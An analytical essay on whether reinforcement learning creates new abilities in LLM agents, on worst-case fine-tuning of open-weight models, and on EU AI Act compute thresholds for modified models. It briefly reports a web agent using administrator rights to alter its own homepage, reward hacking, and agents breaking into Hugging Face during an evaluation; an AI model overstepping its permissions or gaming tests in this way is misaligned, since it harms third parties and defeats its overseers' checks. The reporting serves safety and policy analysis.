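Evaluators look for latent abilities by letting a model try the same problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so an ordinary benchmark score is pass@1. At a success rate of $p$ per attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a 5% success rate has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. The chance is 47% at a success rate of 1%, and 6% at 0.1%.

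One model can have a higher average pass@1 than another over a set of problems but a lower average pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one of these rates to 90% but lowers the other to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while the average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at $k = 128$. As training went on, pass@1 rose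 and pass@256 fell.

Given enough attempts at a mathematics problem, a model will sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of school-level problems, the model before reinforcement learning solved 25 at least once but in less than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

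Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Distillation, by contrast, added new patterns of reasoning. The study is good evidence about problems a model answers in a single response, but it did not test agents. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might do more.

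Training on problems in a deliberate order, or curriculum, may also add abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2026 reply, claims that it can. This is plausible because practice on easier problems may raise a model's success rate on a hard one above zero, which gives GRPO some successes to reinforce. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 16.0% of the harder tasks in a crafting game before training. Training on easy and hard tasks together raised this to 52.3%, and training on the easy ones first raised it to 64.0%. These are averages over single attempts, so they don't settle whether the hard tasks were beyond the model's ability before training.

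### Tests on agents

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, applied pass@k to an agent with a search tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, then gave each version 64 attempts at 300 new problems. Some problems needed two searches, in either order. Others needed a second search that depended on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Mathematics problems, which the agent had to solve without tools, served as a control. Each row of the table covers 100 problems, and a problem counts as solved if any of the 64 attempts succeeded.

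| Problems | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Solved only after reinforcement learning | Solved only before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the trained agent's lead grew as the number of attempts rose, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what an agent can do.

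The evidence is weak. If training had no effect and six problems switched between solved and unsolved by chance, they would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten against two, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so there may be a real effect. But failing a problem 64 times does not prove that a model can't solve it, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail 64 times in a row more often than not. Training also slightly lowered the success rate of single attempts at the dependent searches, from 36.3% to 33.5%, so this run poorly represents those that doubled or tripled an agent's benchmark score.

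Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting. The trained agent didn't learn to carry out longer chains of searches, and the parts of its successful attempts that the untrained model was least likely to produce were in the reasoning about the search results. By Li and Liu's definition, reweighting could still count as creating an ability if it brings a solution within practical reach.

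By contrast, the model trained by imitation could no longer answer seven of the dependent-search questions, but could answer three new ones. In 64 attempts at a question, the untrained model tried about 40 different sequences of searches on average, compared with about 45 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and about 15 for the one trained by imitation. The demonstrations came from the dataset's notes on where each answer could be found, whereas Yue and colleagues' distilled models had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The two results are compatible because what a model gains from imitation depends on the demonstrations.

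Evidence from software agents is also mixed. Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and its best score in several attempts both rose throughout training, and argues that training therefore did more than concentrate the model on solutions it already favoured. But the best score in a few attempts would be expected to rise under either explanation, because the untrained models in Yue and colleagues' study caught up with the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts. In SWE-Master, by contrast, most of the gain from reinforcement learning disappeared when another model picked the best of eight attempts, which looks more like bringing out existing abilities. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, agrees with Yue and colleagues, concluding that the limits of the base model "remain largely unbreached".

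### Why long tasks blur the distinction

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, so a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly improve the agent's chance of finishing. If an agent performs each step correctly 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, it completes a 30-step task 21% of the time. At 99% reliability per step, it completes the task 74% of the time.

| Steps in the task | Success at 95% per step | At least one success in 64 attempts at 95% | Success at 99% per step |
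|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | Over 99.9% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 32% | 37% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 13% |

The training made the same change to each step in both tasks, but its effect would look different to an evaluator who had given the untrained agent 64 attempts at each. On the 30-step task, the untrained agent would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, so the training would seem to have brought out an existing ability. On the 200-step task, all 64 attempts would almost certainly have failed, so the training would seem to have added a new ability.

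Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so their success rates need not fall this fast. Their mistakes also cluster on particular steps. If one step requires knowledge that the model lacks, repeating the attempt will not help, however reliable the other steps become. Still, the calculation shows how Yue and colleagues could be right about short problems while developers see agents go from almost always failing at a task to reliably completing it.

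An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by testing a model on shorter stretches of a task. A model that can do each stretch fairly reliably is a good candidate for training, even if it has never completed the whole task. Someone has to divide the task up in advance, which is easier for repairing a known bug than for an open-ended project.

### Predicting what a base model could become

The untrained chat model solved 31.0% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, while the finished Nebius agent solved 39.0% with a single attempt at each. An evaluator who had treated the score from this modest ten-attempt test as an upper limit would have underestimated what a few days of training could achieve.

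More attempts give a better estimate but take more compute. Testing a model 64 times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified takes 32,000 rollouts, nearly a third as many as Together AI used to train DeepSWE, though the evaluator doesn't spend compute on updating the weights. The method also requires a reliable way to recognize a success, since a rare correct answer is no use to someone who can't tell it from the wrong ones.

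Pretraining loss, the error in a model's predictions of text, gives a clue to how well the model will do after reinforcement learning, and takes less compute to measure. Cursor further pretrained three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on different amounts of code. It then trained each version briefly by imitation and put all three through the same reinforcement learning. The lower a version's loss on Cursor's own code before reinforcement learning, the higher its reward after a fixed number of updates. Cursor also used loss on its own code as one of its tests when it chose Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2.

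Three versions of one model are too few to establish a general law, and the loss on a company's code may not predict success in other fields. But the finding suggests that knowledge from pretraining limits how much a given amount of reinforcement learning can achieve. Tests of the base model are therefore informative, even if they can't show everything a trained agent will do. But they become outdated if a newcomer adds more pretraining, as Cursor did.

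### Training a model to find its worst case

A developer can also do the further training itself and test the result before it releases the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that testing only the released version would miss part of the risk, because others can modify the weights.

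In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who could not have made a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, about 40 times the estimated cost of the DeepSWE run. Playing that role, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make one version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The biology version could browse the web during training, and the cybersecurity version worked on competition puzzles in a sandbox.

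OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had judged to be below "High", the capability level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. The biology scores improved substantially, partly because the model became more willing to answer and partly because it became more able, but on average they stayed at or below o3's. The cybersecurity gain was small enough to be due to chance, and the model failed every exercise in a simulated network unless it had hints. OpenAI concluded that neither version reached "High", and it released gpt-oss.

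Most of the failures in cybersecurity came from weak general agent skills. The model managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that their training did little to fix this, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. The study is therefore a poor guide to how similar training would affect a base model without that earlier training.

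They also point out that needing hundreds of attempts would deter an attacker who wants to go unnoticed on a live system. Elicitation that makes a rare success dependable can therefore greatly increase the danger without adding any new ability.

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for "High". The review's scope excluded a case that matters for registration, in which a biology company retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. The study did not try to estimate what others could achieve by starting from those weights.

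Wallace and colleagues list other limits, including small training sets and a simple harness. Their result also applies to only one model from 2025, and open-weight models have since become much stronger. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of a newer model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested stronger models without training them further. It found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed Claude model from that February. AISI did not tune the models for its tests, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

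The open-weight models were further behind on a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked knowledge of cybersecurity or the ability to sustain a plan over so many steps. Agentic post-training targets the second weakness, and by the simple calculation above, a modest gain in reliability would make a large difference over 32 steps.

In biology, RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the open-weight models its researchers tested were "quite comparable" to frontier ones, and that getting information from a model is only a small part of what an attacker would have to do. That research, too, covers released models, not what training them further as agents might add.

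### Whether skill carries over to other fields

If training on harmless office work or software also made a model more capable in dangerous fields, a regulator could not judge an agent by its stated purpose. Xi and colleagues tested how far skills transfer by training Qwen2.5 models in one environment at a time and testing them in five. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the gains in percentage points were:

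| Trained in | Kind of task | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Online shopping | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA | Answering questions by searching | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | Crafting items in a game | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | Moving around a simple grid world | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the environment where the model trained and about 3 points elsewhere. Training in one environment could also lower scores in another, as when training in BabyAI cut the model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Skills carried over well within a single environment, where a model trained only on the easier shopping tasks improved by 60 points on the harder ones.

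A developer who wants a broader agent can train it in several environments. Xi and colleagues found that a model trained in one environment after another forgot little, and that training in a mix of environments gave the best overall balance. The narrowness they measured therefore comes partly from training in a single environment.

Two more recent experiments also found some transfer. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes training on 160 artificial variants of 20 difficult kinds of task. Success on the original 20 tasks rose from 26% to 85%, and on 179 tasks of other kinds it rose from 54% to 63%. The second group had less room to improve, but training also removed a much smaller share of its failures, 19% compared with about 80% in the first group. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), reinforcement learning on about 2,000 general tool-use tasks raised scores on two other agent benchmarks by 7.8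 and 9.8 points. Scores on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks held steady or rose modestly.

*Connect the Dots* (2026) claims only "a certain degree of cross-domain generalization" for agents trained on simple games and tested on other kinds of task. Zhai and colleagues' search agent did not improve at mathematics. These results fit Ord's suspicion that reinforcement learning mostly improves what a model practises, though training on varied tasks seems to produce more general habits.

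How well training transfers to dangerous abilities may depend more on the similarity between environments than on the subject. Xi and colleagues found that transfer was weaker when the new environment required different knowledge or gave the agent different observations and actions. A shopping site and a grid world have little in common, but a software agent and a security agent may use the same terminal and many of the same programs. Training in software repair might therefore carry over to cybersecurity better than these averages suggest, especially since poor time management and careless tool use held gpt-oss back. None of these experiments tested that directly.

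### Side effects on behaviour

Training also changes how an agent goes about its work, sometimes in ways its developer did not intend. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 would start to leave long passages of reasoning in its code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal. Cursor monitors training for such habits and adds rewards to discourage them. A team that doesn't monitor for them might release an agent with these habits.

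Some habits learned in training suit the training environment but not other environments. After practice on the easier BabyAI tasks, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters took an average of 4.2 turns on BabyAI tasks, down from 10.8. Xi and colleagues count this as greater efficiency, and in BabyAI it is. But an agent that has learned to finish quickly could do worse on a task that needs more exploration. They did not test whether this explains the fall in WebShop scores.

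A more serious case is the web agent that used its administrator rights to add a shortcut to its own homepage. Its base model almost never completed the office tasks, so an evaluator testing it on them would have been unlikely to see the shortcut succeed. Even if the base model could already perform every step, which behaviour became common depended on the rewards and permissions in the later training. Reward hacking also depends on the later training, because it exploits flaws in the next developer's tests, which an evaluator of the base model cannot know in advance.

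Good behaviour may not carry over either. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) starts from the premise that agents that behave safely on some tasks can behave unsafely on others. A developer who trains an agent to ask before deleting files in a code project cannot assume that it will ask before cancelling a customer's order. To find out, someone has to test the finished agent with the tools and permissions it will have in use.

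## European Union rules on modified models

Under the European Union's AI Act, the compute an original developer uses for agentic post-training counts towards its model's total. Training by an outsider matters only if it uses a great deal of compute or if the European Commission intervenes. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. Although the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

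Legislators have since amended the Act through the AI Omnibus package. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a notice from the summer of 2026, lists new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images without consent, and later dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems. None of these changes affects modified models, and the notice still refers providers to the July 2025 guidelines.

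### The original developer's later training

The Act imposes duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the Union market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the duties for models with systemic risk also apply.

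The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run. Any later changes made by the provider or on its behalf count as part of the same model, even after release, so the compute they use is added to the model's total. If Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with another 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^25 and Alibaba would have to notify the Commission. Providers should estimate the total before pretraining starts and track it for as long as the model is in use.

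A provider might argue that the count of cumulative compute stops at release, because Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes it as including work to improve a model "prior to deployment". The Commission seems to disagree, since it instructs providers to keep monitoring the total. Training a new version also happens before that version's own deployment, so the phrase could still cover it.

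The fourth premise of the argument is therefore mostly false for original developers. The European rule counts their agentic post-training toward the total, and they have to report it if it takes the total past the threshold.

### Outsiders and the one-third test

The Commission calls anyone else who changes a model a downstream modifier. A modifier takes on a provider's duties only by making a "significant change" to how general or capable the model is, or to the systemic risk it poses. The European Commission offers compute as an indicator of such a change. If $C_0$ is the training compute of the original model and $C_m$ the compute used for the modification, the modifier becomes a provider when

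$$C_m > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_0.$$

For ordinary training, the number of parameters is the same in the original training and the modification, so it cancels out of the compute comparison. To cross the threshold, the modifier must therefore train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Qwen3-32B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, that means more than 12 trillion.

For DeepSWE, the threshold is a third of Qwen3-32B's pretraining compute, or about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is some 240 times the upper estimate for the DeepSWE run. Nobody has reported a ruling on the case, but on these estimates the training clearly would not make Together AI and Agentica the providers of a general-purpose model. If they built the agent into a product, they might have separate duties under the Act as the provider of an AI system.

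Yet the same run nearly doubled the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which most people would call a significant change in its capabilities. The Commission chose one third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but smaller modifications may do so too. The Commission allows for this in its guidelines by calling the criterion indicative. In its published answers to common questions, however, it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third, and that the high threshold is meant to spare most developers. A small team would reasonably rely on these answers.

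The Commission says it made the threshold relative because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large models more harshly. This is a good argument for adjusting the threshold to the number of parameters, but the original compute also depends on the number of training tokens. If two models have the same size and one had twice as much pretraining data, an outsider can use twice as much compute to modify that model before becoming its provider. Better-trained models are usually better candidates for agentic post-training, so the rule allows the most compute to modifiers who start from the strongest models of a given size.

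For base models that already pose systemic risk, the European Commission adds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification using more than a third of the original training compute will change the risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Wallace and colleagues' experiment with gpt-oss shows that a provider can at least try to do so by training its own model to find the worst case. But such tests can miss behaviour that comes from the rewards and permissions an outsider chooses, and training the web agent that edited its own homepage took only a tiny fraction of the one-third threshold.

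### When the original compute is unknown

If a modifier cannot know or estimate how much compute training the original model took, the European Commission sets a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise.

The second value is surprisingly low. For Qwen2.5-72B, the ordinary test gives 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 80 times as much. If the developer of a similar model had kept the amount of training data secret, a modifier would become a provider after slightly more than three runs the size of the DeepSWE upper estimate. Reaching that total would still take more than five months on a single machine with eight H100 chips at 30% of their rated speed. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to look for the missing figures, or to choose a base model with published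 ones. Two teams doing the same training can also have different duties because one base model is better documented.

A company can also become a model's provider regardless of how much compute it uses. If the original developer has clearly excluded the model from the Union market, a company that builds it into a product and sells that product there counts as the model's provider, whether or not it has changed the weights.

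### Training through an API

A customer can pay to have a model trained without receiving its weights. The customer supplies either examples or tasks with rewards, and the model's owner runs the training. The customer then uses the trained model through an application programming interface (API), which connects to the owner's computers online. The European Commission says in a footnote that whether the owner or the customer is modifying the model depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

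If control determines whose training this is, much of it belongs to the original provider. The compute would then count towards the provider's total, and the provider would have to include the trained versions in its systemic risk assessment. One advantage is that the company that keeps the weights can test and withdraw each version, but the customer may know far more about what the agent is for. The guidelines also leave open how to count the compute when a thousand customers each train their own version. Adding it all together would give a total that doesn't match the compute used for any one model, while counting each version separately would rarely change the base model's status.

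Control over the weights also helps identify the provider of Composer 2. In a statement quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026), Moonshot said that Cursor uses Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform under an authorized commercial partnership. Moonshot's permission does not by itself make the training Moonshot's own. According to Cursor, its training cluster calculated and uploaded each update to the weights, and Fireworks' machines downloaded it to generate more rollouts. So Fireworks held copies of the weights, but Cursor decided how they changed. Cursor also sells the result under its own name, which makes it the natural candidate for provider.

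### Which operations count

The Commission defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model has systemic risk, the provider must use the cumulative total of all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. An outsider who further trains a base model below 10^25 FLOP therefore needs the narrow definition for the one-third test and the broad one for the 10^25 test.

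The guidelines do not mention reinforcement-learning rollouts. The closest comparison is synthetic data, which is training data written by a model. If such data is not public, the European Commission wants the cumulative total to include the compute used to generate all of it, even the parts the developer discards. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. Rollouts are also text that a model writes for training, so the same treatment seems right. If so, the total for the run in which Chen and colleagues saw 60% of the rollouts discarded would have to include the compute used to generate those rollouts.

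The narrow definition is harder to apply to rollouts. Generating a rollout changes no weights, and the Commission discusses data generation only in connection with the cumulative total. But reinforcement learning cannot calculate an update without rollouts, so a regulator could argue that generating them contributes directly. In the table, "probably" and "unclear" mark inferences from the general wording.

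| Use of compute | One-third test, base without systemic risk | 10^25 test |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Counts | Counts |
| Generating rollouts used in training | Unclear | Probably counts |
| Generating rollouts that the developer discards | Probably does not count | Probably counts |
| Running a teacher model to write private demonstrations | Probably does not count | Counts |
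| Running a second model to score attempts | Probably does not count | Probably counts |
| Training a reward model or a teacher | Does not count | Does not count |
| Testing the finished agent | Does not count | Does not count |
| Experiments that only teach the developers something | Does not count | Does not count |

The European Commission does not count the compute used to train parent models for distillation, even if the parent is the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pretraining took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, learned from separately trained expert models. Most of the reinforcement learning behind it might therefore not count, although it plainly contributed to the model's capabilities. If DeepSeek had instead combined the experts by averaging their weights, the compute used to train those weights would have counted. The choice of method could therefore determine whether the model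 crosses the threshold.

Estimates near the threshold are rough, since the Commission accepts any that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. A reported 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore mean anything between 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25. An operation counts the same in every number format, so training in a less precise format doesn't lower the count. The Commission's version of the 6 × P × D formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the count of operations actually performed depends on the active parameters.

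### A base model just below the threshold

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the weights, and an outsider then trains it into an agent with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. But a third of the original compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the outsider does not meet the one-third test.

On a plain reading of the guidelines, nobody then has to notify the Commission. The original developer did not do the added training, so its total stays at 9 × 10^24. The outsider would have to count the base model's compute if it were a provider, but it has not become one. If the original developer had run the same training, or paid the outsider to run it on its behalf, it would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks.

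This gap is fairly narrow. Let $B$ be the base model's compute and $M$ the outsider's. A case falls into the gap if $B + M > 10^{25}$ while $M < B/3$, which is possible only if

$$B > 7.5 \times 10^{24}.$$

With a smaller base model, the outsider passes one third before the total reaches the threshold. Of the five base models in the earlier table, only Qwen2.5-72B and V4-Pro are in the range. The outsider would have to use between 2.2 × 10^24 and 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, and between 3 × 10^23 and 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro. Even the lower figure for V4-Pro is about 30 times the upper estimate for DeepSWE.

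If rollouts do not count towards the one-third test, the gap becomes wider. Updating the weights takes $3/(r+3)$ of the compute in a run that generates $r$ tokens for each one it trains on. The condition then becomes

$$B > \frac{9}{r+12} \times 10^{25},$$

which is 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP when $r$ is 4. This brings Qwen3-32B into the gap. An outsider could give it 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25, while only 1.7 × 10^24 went into updates. That is still below the 2.4 × 10^24 of the one-third test.

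Several companies modifying a model one after another could also take it past the threshold without any of them becoming a provider. If a model starts at 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP and each of three companies adds just under a third of the compute already used, the total comes to nearly 1.07 × 10^25. The Commission compares each modification with the "original model", which could mean the first model in the chain, but four companies could still pass the threshold under that reading. The Commission does not explain whether to add up repeated modifications by one company that has not yet become a provider.

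The gap matters less for the models in it today than because the rule seems inconsistent. It is hard to see why an agent trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should need testing if one company trained it but not if two did. A small team adding 10^22 FLOP won't land in the gap by accident unless the base model is within about 0.1% of the threshold.

### Composer and Kimi K2.5

Unlike a small team, Cursor appears to have supplied most of the compute for its recent models. According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, its successor, Cursor gives its own share as 85%. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* divides the other 15% equally between Kimi K2.5 and an earlier model, Kimi K2. Digital Applied and BestHub are weak sources, but Cursor's own figure for Composer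 2.5 makes the claim about Composer 2 believable.

These shares put Cursor above the one-third threshold, whatever Kimi K2.5's training compute was. If a quarter of the total compute came from the base model, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, which is nine times the threshold. If Cursor's share was 85%, it used 5.7 times as much as Moonshot, or 17 times the threshold.

Applying the 10^25 FLOP threshold requires an estimate of K2.5's training compute. The amount Moonshot used is uncertain, but 6 × 10^24 FLOP is a reasonable working figure. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, that corresponds to about 31 trillion training tokens, close to the 32 to 36 trillion for V4 and Qwen3. On that assumption, K2.5 is below the threshold and its agentic successors are well above it.

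| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share from the base model | About 25% | 15% |
| Assumed compute of the base model | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's own compute | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Total | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Base compute at which the total would be 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows how wrong the working figure could be without changing the result. Composer 2 would stay below the threshold only if K2.5 had trained on fewer than about 13 trillion tokens. For Composer 2.5, the limit is about 8 trillion.

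If the published shares are shares of FLOP, Cursor is the provider of both models and should have notified the Commission about both. This conclusion comes from applying the guidelines to second-hand, rounded figures, and the company's accounts of its training are unclear on several points.

The first is the unit. If Cursor compared chip-hours, its share of the FLOP could be smaller, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Suppose its chips performed a third as many operations per hour as Moonshot's. Cursor's own compute for Composer 2 would fall to 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the total to 1.2 × 10^25, still over the threshold. (Cursor used newer chips for its further pretraining, which pushes in the other direction.)

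Whether the shares include exploratory experiments matters more, because the Commission does not count them. Robinson refers to compute spent on the final model, which suggests that he left them out. If he included them, and only a tenth of Cursor's share went into the final run, the added training for Composer 2 would be 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than a third of the base model's compute, and the total would be 7.8 × 10^24. Composer 2 would then meet neither test. Composer 2.5 would pass the one-third test with 3.4 × 10^24, but its total of 9.4 × 10^24 would be too low for the other test. Cursor would then have the duties of an ordinary provider for Composer 2.5, but not the systemic-risk duties.

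The shares may not be a plain count of FLOP for the final run. At 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 70 trillion tokens of rollouts, or more than a billion rollouts at DeepSWE's limit of 64,000 tokens. Together AI used about 100,000 rollouts. Attention over long histories and further pretraining on code would explain part of the difference. Cursor can also start over 500 environments a second in each cluster, enough for a billion in about 23 days. The figure is therefore possible, but it would make Composer 2's reinforcement-learning run one of the largest described so far.

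Outsiders cannot check it, because the main text of Cursor's technical report gives no total for tokens or FLOP. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* also lists the further pretraining and fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. It is unclear whether Composer 2.5 reuses any of Composer 2's training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that both models start from the same Kimi checkpoint and that Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

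Composer is probably a general-purpose model, though Cursor might argue otherwise, since it describes Composer 2 as specialized for software engineering. The European Commission excludes models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, whatever their compute, but its examples are models that transcribe speech, play chess or enlarge images. The Commission treats code as a form of text, and an agent that can write plans, search the web and run any program on a computer has a much wider range than those examples. Composer has probably also kept many of the general abilities of Kimi K2.5, though nobody seems to have published a test of this.

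Cursor could also accept that Composer is a general-purpose model but argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor reports a score of 79.8% for Composer 2.5, between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 80.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 77.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work with a computer's command line, it scored 69.3%, level with Opus 4.7 but well behind GPT-5.5's 82.7%. Given these scores, the argument would be difficult to make for coding, and easier for fields that Cursor did not train for. Cursor would still have to carry out the duties while the Commission considered the argument.

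Cursor does not discuss Composer 2.5's status under the Act on either of its pages about the model. The question may soon matter less for Cursor, which is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, without a base model. It is using ten times the total compute, which would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP if the comparison is with Composer 2.5.

### Designation by the Commission

Since August 2025, the European Commission has also been able to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision, and it must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

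Designation is the Act's best way to cover agents made by post-training with little compute, because it is based on what the model can do. In the near-threshold example, the Commission could find that the outsider had changed the model significantly, treat the outsider as the provider and designate the agent. The guidelines allow this because the one-third test is only indicative.

It has two serious limits, however. First, the Commission has to know that the agent exists and have some evidence of its abilities, which registration is supposed to supply. Second, the level of ability that counts as high-impact is not fixed, and the Commission expects it to rise as the leading models improve. Small teams have needed one to two years to overtake a leading closed agent on SWE-bench Verified. By the time their agent can do something that once justified close scrutiny, the most advanced models will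 usually have improved further, and the agent may not qualify for designation even though it is just as dangerous as the earlier model was.

A different kind of designation applies to a provider that was required to notify the Commission but did not. Its duties apply from when the model met the threshold, and the Commission can fine the provider.

### When the duty begins

For a large planned training run, the two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can fall before training ends. The same deadline applies when an outside developer modifies a model with systemic risk and uses more than one third of the base model's training compute, because the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

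The Act's reasoning about timing is based on a planned pretraining run. Reinforcement learning is more open-ended, so a modifier may not know that it will pass the one-third threshold until shortly before it does. Cursor's practice of retraining Composer on users' reactions several times a day has no obvious end. Once Cursor is the provider, each update belongs to the same model and adds to its compute total. The guidelines don't require a modifier to keep a running count before it becomes the provider.

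Internal use can also trigger the duties. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the Union. An agent that maintains a company's software could fit this description even if no customer uses it directly.

It is less certain that the Act covers training and testing. Some lawyers argue that it does not apply to a model until the model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless the model gets out of the test environment and affects the Union market. The official gave the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, during an evaluation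 in July 2026. This interpretation may well end up in court. It would also do little to prevent such an attack, since the rules would apply only after the agent had caused the harm.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. An original developer that adds agentic training to such a model in 2026 can apparently still use the 2027 deadline.

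### Enforcement since August 2026

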